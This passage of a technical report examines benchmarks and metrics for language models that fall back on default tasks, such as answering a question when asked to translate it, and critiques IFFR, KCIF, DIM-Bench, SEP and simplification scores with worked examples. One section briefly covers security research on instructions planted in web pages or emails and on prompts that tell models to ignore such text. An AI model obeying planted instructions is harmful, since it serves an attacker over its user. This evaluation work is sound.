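In a hypothetical test of 200 arithmetic problems, a model solves 160 under the standard instruction. When told to double the answer, it still gives the original answer on 40 of those 160, so its IFFR is 40 / 160, or 25%.

Farajidizaji and Raina also report non-standard accuracy, the share of all items where the model gives the original answer despite the non-standard instruction. Suppose the model also gives the original answer on 6 of the 40 problems that it got wrong the first time. Its non-standard accuracy is then 46 / 200, or 23%.

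The two figures are close here because the model is good at arithmetic. A weaker model might solve only 40 of the 200 problems and, under the changed instruction, still give the original correct answer on 30 of those, plus 4 others. Its IFFR is 75% (30 of 40), but its non-standard accuracy is 17% (34 of 200). Lower is better on both metrics, so non-standard accuracy makes the weaker model look more obedient, when its low score mostly reflects worse arithmetic.

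This happened in the Qwen study. On MultiArith, the 0.8B model had a non-standard accuracy of 14.81%, slightly better than the 27B model's 17.22%, but its IFFR was 60.69%, compared with 17.73% for the 27B model. The 0.8B model solved just 8.70% of the problems, however, so its IFFR is based on only about 16 items per wording.

IFFR has a more serious gap, which is that any changed answer counts as compliance. If the correct answer is 14 and the model is supposed to return 28, then 27 improves its score as much as 28 does. In the invented test, the 120 changed answers might include 96 correct doublings and 24 other numbers. An evaluator can report all three outcomes as shares of the 160 solved problems:

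| Outcome under "double the answer" | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer repeated | 40 | 25% |
| Doubled answer, as requested | 96 | 60% |
| Some other answer | 24 | 15% |

This could explain part of the difference between tasks in the Qwen results. The 2B model's IFFR was 84–98% for multiple choice and sentiment but only 22–24% for arithmetic. Perhaps an instruction to double the answer is easier to follow than one to give a wrong answer. But the model also solved only 6–55% of the arithmetic problems, so it had many chances to produce a new number by mistake and have it counted as a success.

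The other two tasks have the opposite problem, since every changed answer satisfies the instruction. Random choice would give an IFFR of about 25% with four options and about 50% with two labels. The 9B model scored 25.09% on RACE-Middle, so IFFR can't rule out that it was guessing. An instruction with a single right output would rule out guessing if the model followed it reliably, such as "choose the option listed after the correct one, or A if the correct one is D".

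The restricted decoding also hides when a model would have refused, asked a question or explained its answer, because the model can only output a letter. This makes scoring simple, but an evaluator who wants to know what users see has to let the model write freely.

### Apply an instruction to a known answer

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) scores the requested output. It takes multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from five existing data sets and adds instructions that transform the answer. The model might have to print the correct option in capitals, spell it backwards, add one to it if it is a number, or sort the incorrect options. Since the correct option is known, a script can work out the expected output and check for an exact match after removing stray spaces and quotation marks.

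The researchers also prepared two sets of wrong outputs for many of the instructions. Outputs in one set suggest that the model failed to follow the instruction, and outputs in the other suggest that it didn't know the answer. In an invented example, the question is "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", the options are A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars and D. Earth, and the instruction is to print the text of the correct answer in capitals.

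| Output | Classification |
|---|---|
| MERCURY | Correct |
| Mercury | Instruction error |
| B | Instruction error |
| VENUS | Knowledge error |
| Venus | Both |
| Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun. | Unclassified |

A model would output "Mercury" or "B" if it did its default task and ignored the rest. "VENUS" shows that the model applied the instruction to the wrong option, an error that can't be detected with IFFR because it excludes questions the model can't answer. The prepared sets covered about 80% of errors. Murthy and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors are mostly worse failures, and their examples of common problems include outputs with reasoning but no final answer.

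All 19 models tested, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, did worse with the added instructions. The baseline was the share of questions where a model printed the correct letter.

| Model | Baseline | Average drop, in points | Drop relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36% | 33 | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 40 | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 30 | 37.3% |
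| Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 34 | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 29 | 36.2% |

These models date from 2024, so the table shouldn't be used to predict how a current model would do. Even for the models tested, the drops aren't near-miss rates, because a model can understand the request and still get a letter wrong. Spelling a phrase backwards is hard for a system that processes text in chunks of several letters. Another instruction asks the model to sort the incorrect options and join up their last characters, which gives it several chances to make a mistake. To separate inability from inattention, an evaluator can supply the answer and ask only for the transformation. If a model can reverse "Mercury" when that is the whole task but prints "Mercury" when it also has to answer the question, difficulty with reversal doesn't fully explain the error.

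The simplest instruction in KCIF, to give the text of the correct option instead of its letter, avoids most of this difficulty. GPT-4o lost 4 points and GPT-4o mini lost 14, and some models kept printing letters. Qwen2.5 7B gained 11 points, so the letter isn't always the easier answer.

KCIF also contains pairs in which the instruction changes but the output should not. For example, "If the answer is a number, add one; otherwise print it as it is" should leave the answer "Mercury" unchanged. Scores on such items still fell, by 10–15% for the strongest models and by 20–30% for the Phi and Qwen families. Instructions about reversing letters or changing case caused larger drops, of 35% for the strongest models. An evaluator who used only pairs that require a change would miss cases where the model reacts to an instruction that doesn't apply.

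### Instructions that run against training habits

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of requests. The researchers listed conventions they had seen in fine-tuning data, such as correct answers, tidy formatting and well-commented code, and then wrote instructions that violate them. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese.

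The next table gives the English scores of o3-high, the best model in the study, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a large model that answers without a thinking stage. The third column uses this report's definitions, not the benchmark's.

| Type | What the model has to do | Typical failure | o3-high | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Point out that none of the options is right | Wrong answer | 56.7 | 34.8 |
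| Intentional textual flaws | Put a set number of typos in each sentence | Broken constraint | 88.4 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Write code with no comments | Broken constraint | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | Broken constraint | 68.4 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Get exactly five of ten easy questions right | Task substitution, if it answers them all correctly | 78.9 | 21.9 |
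| Instructional induction | Answer a simple question that resembles a classic problem | Task substitution | 70.6 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Carry out only the last of several instructions | Task substitution | 84.6 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a passage that contains a false statement | Task substitution, if it answers from memory | 82.1 | 51.9 |

In one example of instructional induction, two people run at different speeds from one end of a 400-metre path to the other, and the model has to say how far each of them ran. The answer is 400 metres, but the speeds can lead the model to work out something else. In one mid-turn item, Claude 4 Opus was supposed to stop summarising and repeat a later passage with three emojis added, but it wrote a summary.

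About half the types can therefore produce near misses, and the overall score mixes them with broken constraints and wrong answers. The inputs also have no matching standard instructions, so a failure may have nothing to do with a default. For example, when Claude 4 Opus had to put one, two and three typos in successive sentences, it put four in the last. This was evidently a counting error made while following the instruction.

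A script can't check most of these outputs, so Zhang and colleagues used LLM judges with a scoring guide for each question. They chose the most accurate judge and prompt layout for each type, which raised agreement with expert-verified scores from 88% to 98%. The 98% may be slightly too high if they measured it on the same responses they used to choose the judges.

The rankings differ from those on the original IFEval. Among the 13 models compared on both, o3-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and second each time. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a thinking model, rose from twelfth to sixth, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct fell from fifth to thirteenth in the paper's chart (fifteenth in its text). A good IFEval score is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles unconventional requests.

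Models with a thinking stage generally did better. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 in English and 70.6 in Chinese, compared with 40.3 and 43.3 for the Instruct version. But on English question correction, the thinking version scored only 5.9, compared with 34.8 for the Instruct version. A model that reasons more may settle on the least bad option, as Claude 4 Opus did when it calculated an answer of 75 grams, didn't find it among the options and chose 45.

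Zhang and colleagues also sampled 32 answers per question and kept the best. Four of the five models they tested this way scored close to 90 or higher. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the tasks are within the models' abilities, but it is little evidence of reliability. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32.

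The newest published scores come from ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026). ByteDance Seed also helped to create the benchmark.

| Model | Inverse IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.6 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 78.9 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.3 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 69.3 |

These scores show little sign of steady progress. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5 had in the original study (73.7 in English and 76.0 in Chinese), and two small models beat larger relatives. Among the five large models, GPT-5.2 came first on COLLIE, a benchmark of constrained writing, but fourth on *Inverse IFEval*. Differences of a point or two mean little, and ByteDance Seed may have run the test differently from the original team. The model card gives only overall scores, so we can't tell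 how many failures were near misses. More recent models are missing.

Scores for single types need care, even in the original study. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives DeepSeek-V3.1 0.00 on deliberately incorrect answers in English. The 2026 version gives 28.7, yet the overall score is 34.42 in both. That type makes up almost a fifth of the questions, so the overall score should have risen by about five points. One of the 2026 figures must therefore be wrong.

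### Odd requests and ordinary ones

Hardly anyone asks a model to answer a question incorrectly. A critic could reasonably say that it is sensible for a model to resist such a request, because developers train models to be accurate and most users who seem to want a wrong answer have probably made a mistake. On this view, a high IFFR shows how a model handles a strange request but is weak evidence of whether it will simplify a leaflet properly.

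The arithmetic task partly answers this objection. Returning 2*x isn't dishonest, yet the smallest Qwen model still gave the undoubled answer on about 60% of the problems it could solve. But doubling is unusual, so the worry about strange requests remains.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their instructions may have no practical use. They compare them to IQ test puzzles, which people rarely meet in daily life but which can still measure a general ability. However, IQ tests are useful partly because their scores predict other things, such as results at school, and Zhang and colleagues don't show that *Inverse IFEval* scores predict performance on everyday requests. The differences from the IFEval rankings suggest that the benchmark measures something new, though not necessarily something that matters to users.

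*Harness-IF* is a better reply because its rules resemble those that software teams write, such as running a check after making a change or leaving no generated cache files behind. Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and all of them did worse on rules that opposed the default. Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all rules but 78.6% of the opposing ones, and GPT-5.5 followed 83.1% and 77.0%. The average gap was 5.8 points, but the overall figure includes the opposing rules, which supplied just over half of its verdicts. Compared with the remaining rules alone, the gap is about 12 points.

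One reason for caution is that an LLM judge was involved in 87% of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample. But the gap also appeared in the verdicts that used only scripts, where it averaged 13 points. The rules also aren't matched pairs. Rules that oppose a default may be longer or harder to carry out, and the comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of opposing the default. Most of the rules constrain how an agent works, so breaking one is rarely a near miss.

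The same experiment is still missing for ordinary rewriting requests, many of which go against a model's likely defaults. A teacher may want a pupil's essay typed up with the spelling mistakes left in, and an exam writer may need three plausible wrong answers to a question. Pairing "copy this essay exactly" with "correct the spelling in this essay" would test the same ability as "choose an incorrect option", using requests that people actually make. The odd instructions are still convenient for testing whether a model can depart from its default at all, because a script can score thousands of them. But an evaluator needs ordinary requests to estimate how often users will meet the failure.

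## Test inputs that themselves read as requests

Some ordinary rewriting jobs conflict with a model's default task because the text to rewrite is itself a question or a command. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, give the example of a researcher who wants to translate English maths problems into Chinese. The model may solve a problem, in either language, instead of translating it, which is a task substitution. They call the cause "instructional distraction", meaning that the input text resembles an instruction, so the model carries it out.

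The mistake is understandable, since most people who send a model a maths problem want the answer. Standard models also receive the instruction and the input text as a single sequence of tokens, with little to separate them, because a token starts with the same internal representation in either role. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that the model then has to infer from context whether to carry out a piece of text or process it.

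Translation products can have the same problem. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that the app's Advanced mode sometimes answered questions such as "What is your purpose?" instead of translating them, while the older Classic mode didn't. The users who reported this were trying to make the app chat, so their reports don't show how often it happens with ordinary text.

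### DIM-Bench

Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark, DIM-Bench, that combines four operations with five kinds of input text. Each of the 20 combinations has 100 items, which makes 2,000 in total. The operations are rewriting (in the sense of paraphrasing), proofreading, translation out of English and style transfer, which means changing the tone. The input texts come from existing data sets:

- Reasoning inputs are multiple-choice science questions.
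- Code generation inputs are requests to write or change a program.
- Maths inputs are problems in plain language.
- Bias detection inputs describe a scene and end with a multiple-choice question that invites a stereotype, such as "Who is a lazy person?"
- Question-answering inputs are long summaries of stories, each followed by a question.

The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They labelled the instruction and the input in every prompt. The table shows the share of outputs that passed, averaged over the six models.

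| Operation | Question answering | Bias detection | Reasoning | Code generation | Maths | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.301 |
| Rewriting | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.397 |
| Proofreading | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.458 |
| Translation | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.526 |
| All operations | 0.051 | 0.208 | 0.493 | 0.612 | 0.738 | |

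The kind of input affected scores more than the operation did. Maths problems, the example that motivated the study, were the easiest inputs to process correctly. Larger models didn't always do better. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.56 over the 20 combinations and GPT-4o 0.47, while the small Qwen model (0.46) slightly outscored Llama 3.1 70B (0.44).

All six models date from 2024, so these scores are outdated. The design is still useful if an evaluator fixes some gaps in the scoring.

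### Work through the judge's questions

GPT-4o judged each output by answering two or three yes-or-no questions, and the output passed only if every answer was the desired one. For example, the instruction might be to translate this invented maths problem into French: "A ferry carries 40 passengers on each crossing. How many passengers does it carry in 3 crossings?" The desired answers to GPT-4o's questions are in brackets.

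| Output | Is it a maths problem? (Yes) | Does it add information? (No) | Is it in French? (Yes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Un ferry transporte 40 passagers à chaque traversée. Combien de passagers transporte-t-il en 3 traversées ? | Yes | No | Yes | Pass |
| 120 passengers | No | Yes | No | Fail |
| Le ferry transporte 120 passagers en 3 traversées. | No | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| The correct translation, followed by "Réponse : 120." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fail |

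The second and third outputs are task substitutions. The fourth is a translation with an unwanted addition. An evaluator who wants a near-miss rate should therefore keep the answers to the separate questions as well as the overall result.

For the other three operations, the question about language is dropped without a replacement, so the judge doesn't check whether the model reworded, corrected or changed the tone of the text. If the instruction were to paraphrase the ferry problem, an unchanged copy would still be a maths problem with no added information, so it would pass. A model that copied every input could therefore get full marks on 15 of the 20 combinations. DIM-Bench tests whether a model avoids answering the input, so an evaluator has to add a question about whether it performed the operation.

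Good outputs can also fail the questions. An "emotional and dramatic" version of a maths problem will probably contain some new detail, which the judge may count as added information. This could be one reason style transfer scored lowest. Outputs for question-answering inputs have to end with a question, so a paraphrase that turns the question into a statement fails even if the model hasn't answered it.

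### Use simple scripts as a second check

The scores for question-answering inputs were so low that Hwang and colleagues also checked the length of the outputs. The inputs averaged between 744 and 905 tokens, depending on the operation, and a translation or paraphrase should be roughly as long. Most outputs had no more than 200 tokens.

Outputs that short can't contain the whole passage, so the check supports the judge's finding that the models rarely did the task. It doesn't show what they did instead, because a summary or a refusal would also be short. The researchers therefore read the failures and found that most were attempts to answer the question. A normal length is weak evidence that a model did the task, because a copy of the passage also has the right length, as does an output that translates 800 tokens of story and then answers the final question instead of translating it.

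Part of the shortfall may also come from the set-up. The system prompt, a standing message before every item, included the instruction to "output concisely", which fits a one-line answer better than a long translation. Every DIM-Bench passage ends with a question, so we can't tell how many of these outputs would have been too short without one.

An even simpler script can check the translation of single questions. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, translated questions from a set of 817 and counted the outputs that ended with a question mark. They did this because BLEU, a standard score based on the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, could score the wrong output higher. In one case, a good translation of a question about films banned in Australia scored 23, while an answer to the question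 scored 39 because it reused more of the reference's wording.

The tested models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 generation, were more likely to answer a question instead of translating it if it was in English. For Russian, where the same models translated in both directions, 90% of translations into English ended with a question mark, compared with 71% of translations from English. The real gap may be larger, because some Llama 2 models repeated the English question when the prompt had no example translation, and the script counted those copies as successes. A language check would catch them.

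### Vary the prompt and the length of the input

Hwang and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt as possible remedies, using Llama 3.1 70B and the translation items. The first was an obvious one, a warning to treat the input as text and not solve any question or instruction in it. The second asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third put the instruction after the input text.

| Prompt | Reasoning | Code generation | Maths | Bias detection | Question answering |
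|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Explicit warning | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Instruction last | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

The paper gives two different baselines for question answering. The standard prompt scores 0.00 in this comparison but 0.09 in the main results, for the same model and task. The other four baselines match. The difference affects the paper's conclusion that step-by-step reasoning improved the average. Step-by-step reasoning averages 0.586 over the five inputs, which beats the standard prompt if the question-answering baseline is 0.00 (an average of 0.576) but not if it is 0.09 (0.594).

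The explicit warning comes out ahead either way, averaging 0.620. However, each score comes from a single run on 100 items with some randomness in the output, so gains of four or five points could easily be due to chance. The warning is easy enough to include anyway, but it clearly didn't solve the problem for this model.

Putting the instruction last had the largest effect, and it lowered scores. The score for code requests fell most, from 0.82 to 0.08, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the order made the prompt ambiguous, since "Write a function that reverses a list. Translate into French" could be a request to do both things in turn. An evaluator testing position should keep clear labels around the input text, so that only the order changes.

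Longer inputs also did worse. Hwang and colleagues made four sets of question-answering inputs to translate, with these results:

| Average input length in tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 362 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 743 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,087 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3,007 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

They suggest that a longer passage makes the instruction harder to follow because it puts more distance between the instruction and the question. The request for concise output is another possible explanation, because a full translation of a longer passage departs further from that request. Moving the question to the start of the passage would help separate the two explanations, since it would change the distance but not the total length.

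Length can't be the only factor. Among the translation items, GPT-4o scored 0.96 on maths problems and 0.26 on bias questions, although the two had similar average lengths (54 and 67 tokens).

### Measure the separation of instructions and data

In DIM-Bench, the request is the whole input text or its main point. Other studies test whether a model reacts to a stray request inside ordinary text. Much of this research comes from computer security, where researchers worry that someone will plant instructions in a web page or an email. The same measures work for requests that are there for innocent reasons.

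Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, offer a formal definition. It uses a short request, called a probe, and compares what happens when the probe is part of the instruction with what happens when it is part of the data, meaning the input text. Let s be the task, d the data and x the probe, and let g(a, b) be the model's probability distribution over outputs when a is the instruction and b is the data. Then:

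separation = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

D measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over items. If a model just joined s and d into one text, moving the probe from the end of s to the start of d would change nothing, so separation would be zero.

It isn't practical to calculate this for a real model, because there are too many possible outputs. The team's benchmark, SEP, instead looks for a "witness", a word that is very likely to appear if the model answers the probe and very unlikely otherwise. One item asks for the sentiment of a text about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. The witness is "murder". The practical score is:

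separation score = (items with the witness only when the probe is in the instruction) / (items with the witness when the probe is in the instruction)

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 probes when they are in the instruction, and still answers 112 of those 160 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 48 / 160, or 30%. As with IFFR, the denominator leaves out items the model couldn't do. The benchmark reports the share it could do, here 160 / 200 or 80%, as "utility".

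SEP has 9,160 items. Of the nine models in the original study, Phi-3-mini had the lowest separation score (13.3%) and Gemma-2B the highest (73.2%), while GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Prompts that marked the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it raised the average score by about 24 points and GPT-4's score to 95.3%. The warning in DIM-Bench had a much smaller effect, but the models and tasks were different. GPT-4 wrote many of SEP's tasks and texts, which may have given it an advantage.

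*ASIDE* reports newer scores. Qwen3 8B scored 45.3% after ordinary instruction tuning and 71.4% with a modified design that gives data tokens their own starting representations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.1% with the modified design. These scores can't be compared with those in the original study, because the *ASIDE* researchers trained the models themselves. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored 44.3% in the original study and 68.7% after ordinary tuning in *ASIDE*.

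These percentages cannot be converted into a near-miss rate. In the crow example, GPT-4 performed the requested operation, correctly calling the text negative, but also answered the probe. Conversely, a model that returned the product text unchanged would not have performed the operation, but the item would count in its favour because the output would never mention "murder".

Another approach is to look for separation inside the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B for text from instructions and text from users. The maximum mean discrepancy between them, which is zero for identical distributions, rose from about 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then declined towards the output. This suggests that the model partly distinguishes the two and then loses some of the distinction.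 But if the two sets of text also differed in subject or wording, that would add to the distance too. An evaluator still has to read outputs to find out whether the model did the task.

### Newer models and stray notes

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu et al., 2026) introduces DistractionIF, the most recent benchmark of this kind, in which a model has to translate, polish, extract information from or otherwise process a realistic document. Each document contains three leftover notes that resemble instructions, such as an editor's comment or a remark about the output format. GPT-4o checks each output against five criteria: one for the main task, one for each note and one for format. An output has to meet all five. The models tested include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

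No model was fully reliable. With thinking turned off, the average pass rate within the Qwen3 family fell from 65.97% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter one. Turning thinking on made the conventional models, of up to about 32 billion parameters, worse, but it helped three models with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this design from that of size.

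The paper argues that larger models read too much into the notes. That may be right, but small models could also score well because they change very little. The paper describes them as preserving all the notes and formatting, which is appropriate in a translation but could indicate minimal effort in a polishing task. Scoring the unchanged documents as if they were outputs would show how much credit the criteria give a model for making no changes.

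The pass rate also combines different faults. If a model translates a document correctly but returns it in JSON because of a stray note, it has done the operation but also obeyed a constraint the user never set. Only the first criterion, on the main task, is close to a test for near misses, so a separate pass rate for it would be useful.

Size has no consistent effect across these studies. Larger Qwen3 models did worse on DistractionIF, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on SEP with the basic prompt. In DIM-Bench, however, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.44 and the 8B version only 0.16. Zverev and colleagues suspect that stronger models do worse on SEP because they can manage both tasks at once. This wouldn't help explain DIM-Bench failures in which the model gives an answer instead of a translation.

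### Add a plain version of each input

An evaluator testing a current model can isolate the effect of the request by pairing each input with a plain statement, such as "Who repaired the ferry on Tuesday?" with "The engineer repaired the ferry on Tuesday." The instruction, the topic and most of the words stay the same, but only one of the two inputs is a question. If the model translates 97 of 100 statements but only 80 of the matching questions, the 17-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the question form matters. If it translates 80 of each, something other than the question form is causing the failures.

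For long passages, the plain version can be the same passage with its final question changed to a statement. The system prompt should be the one the product will use, without an extra request for brevity. It also helps to record whether the model only answered the question or also translated the passage, because a script can often remove an extra answer but can't recover a missing translation.

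## Check whether a simplification is simpler

Evaluators can start with an easy check on a translation, which is whether the language changed. They can't do this for a simplification, because a good one stays in the language of the input text and shares many of its words. Researchers usually collect simplifications written by people, called references, and measure how closely a model's output resembles them. Several standard metrics give high scores to sentences the model hasn't simplified at all.

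### Count shared words with BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, the translation metric mentioned earlier, measures how many of the output's words and word sequences also appear in a reference. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, give the formula as:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ w_n log p_n)

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and p_n is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in a reference. The weights w_n are normally equal and n normally runs from 1 to 4, so the second part of the formula is the geometric mean of four shares. BP is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

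ROUGE is a family of similar metrics from research on summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the output's length gives precision (p), and dividing it by the reference's length gives recall (r). The score is usually their F1, which is 2pr / (p + r).

Suppose the input text is "The ferry stopped running on Monday owing to mechanical failure" and the only reference is "The ferry stopped running on Monday because it broke down". The table shows scores for three invented outputs. The scores are based only on single words and word pairs, because the third output shares no three-word sequence with the reference and would get a BLEU score of zero under the usual settings.

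| Output | Words matched | Pairs matched | BP | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: The ferry stopped running on Monday owing to mechanical failure | 6 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 1 | 57.7 | 60.0 |
| Truncation: The ferry stopped running on Monday owing to | 6 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 0.779 | 57.0 | 66.7 |
| Simplification: The ferry broke down on Monday | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.513 | 39.8 | 50.0 |

For the copy, BLEU is 1 × √(0.600 × 0.556) = 0.577, or 57.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Both metrics rank the only good output last. The reference writer left the first six words unchanged, so a model that changes nothing gets credit for all six. The simplification uses only words from the reference, but it loses almost half its BLEU score for being short.

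### Score the unchanged input first

Before scoring any model, an evaluator should calculate the copy baseline by scoring the input texts as though they were outputs. Sulem and colleagues showed the need for this baseline. They asked four people to split Wikipedia sentences into shorter ones where possible without harming the grammar or meaning, then compared these versions with unchanged copies of the first 70 sentences.

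| | Copy | Human splits |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, eight references | 94.63 | 73.03 |
| BLEU, one reference | 59.85 | 43.90 |
| Grammar, rated by people (1–5) | 4.80 | 4.43 |
| Meaning preservation, rated by people (1–5) | 5.00 | 4.70 |

The copy beat the human versions by more than 20 points with eight references. Extra references are supposed to make BLEU fairer by allowing for different wordings. But each writer leaves different parts of a sentence alone, so between them the references can contain nearly every phrase in the input. (The single reference came from Simple English Wikipedia and the other eight from online workers, so the number of references may not explain the whole difference.)

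One objection is that none of these references contained split sentences, so anyone who split a sentence was bound to lose points. Sulem and colleagues tested this by using the human splits as references for six automatic systems. Systems with higher BLEU scores still tended to get lower ratings for simplicity, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Six systems are too few for a precise figure, but the correlation was also negative with the ordinary references, between −0.42 and −0.81. When none of the systems split sentences, BLEU ranked them much as similarity to the input did, with correlations above 0.8.

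Each task needs its own copy baseline. In *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested models on 119 English tasks and 35 tasks in other languages. Copying the input scored an average ROUGE-L of only 14.2 in English and 5.4 in the other languages, because in many tasks, such as classification, the right answer looks nothing like the input. But they warn that a copy can score highly on rewriting and error correction.

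The researchers also tried copying the answer from a random example in the prompt. This scored 28.5 in English but 50.3 on the other track, where InstructGPT scored 52.8. They had balanced the labels in their test tasks, so in classification a copied label is about as good as a guess. InstructGPT was therefore only 2.5 points better than a method that ignores the input text. Without that baseline, 52.8 would look like evidence that InstructGPT had understood about half of what it was told.

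An average score can also hide individual sentences that a system copied unchanged. *EASSE* (Alva-Manchego, Scarton and colleagues, 2019) describes a software package that scores simplifications and reports the share of sentences a system returns word for word. An older system, Dress-Ls, left 26% of its sentences unchanged, yet its BLEU score of 80.12 was the second highest of five. An exact-match count is the easiest near-miss measure to compute for simplification, but it misses copies with one trivial change, so an evaluator should also look at the outputs most similar to their inputs.

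If the test still contains sentences that were already simple, the evaluator can use the share of sentences the human writers left unchanged as a baseline.

### Penalise copying with iBLEU and SARI

Two metrics try to correct for copying by comparing the output with the input as well as the references. The simpler one is iBLEU, which Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *A Constrained Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Model for Sentence Simplification*, define for an output O, a reference R and an input I. (This isn't the Zhang team behind *Inverse IFEval*.)

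iBLEU = α × BLEU(O, R) − (1 − α) × BLEU(O, I)

The second term is a penalty for resembling the input, and α sets how much it counts. The choice of α can decide the result. In the ferry example, the scores are:

| Output | BLEU against the input | iBLEU, α = 0.9 | iBLEU, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100.0 | 42.0 | 10.4 |
| Truncation | 77.9 | 43.5 | 16.5 |
| Simplification | 26.5 | 33.1 | 19.9 |

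With the smaller penalty, the copy still scores almost nine points higher than the simplification. Sulem and colleagues found that iBLEU also correlated negatively with simplicity ratings of real outputs in every test that used the ordinary references.

SARI is now the most common metric for simplification. It checks three operations separately: adding words that weren't in the input, keeping words that were, and deleting the rest. For each operation, precision is the share of the model's changes (or words kept) that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the changes in the reference that the model also made. Alva-Manchego and colleagues calculate an F1 score for each operation and n-gram length, then average over the lengths:

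f_op(n) = 2 × p_op(n) × r_op(n) / (p_op(n) + r_op(n))

F_op = (1/k) × Σ f_op(n), for n from 1 to k

SARI = (F_add + F_keep + F_delete) / 3

In the ferry example, k is 2. The copy keeps all ten words and the reference keeps six of them, so precision is 6/10, recall is 6/6 and F1 is 0.750. For word pairs, precision is 5/9 and recall is 5/5, so F1 is 0.714. The average, 0.732, is the copy's "keep" score. The copy adds and deletes nothing, so its other two scores are zero.

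The truncation deletes "mechanical" and "failure", two of the four words missing from the reference. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.667, with the same result for pairs. The simplification adds "broke" and "down", two of the four new words in the reference, so its F1 for added words is also 0.667. It creates three new pairs, but only "broke down" is among the reference's four, so F1 for added pairs is 0.286. The "add" score is the average of these two F1 values, 0.476.

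| Output | Add | Keep | Delete | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.0 | 73.2 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Truncation | 0.0 | 84.5 | 66.7 | 50.4 |
| Simplification | 47.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 | 64.2 |

SARI ranks the simplification first and the copy last, as it should. When the references change something, a copy can't score above 33.3 because it scores zero on two of the three operations. But the truncation, an unfinished sentence, scores twice as high as the copy.

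The truncation can even outscore the simplification. SARI as proposed scores deletions by precision alone, whereas EASSE uses F1. With precision alone, the truncation's "delete" score rises to 100 because its few deletions are all correct. Its SARI becomes 61.5, compared with 59.4 for the simplification. Evaluators should therefore say which version they used and never compare scores from different versions.

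### Try truncation as a second baseline

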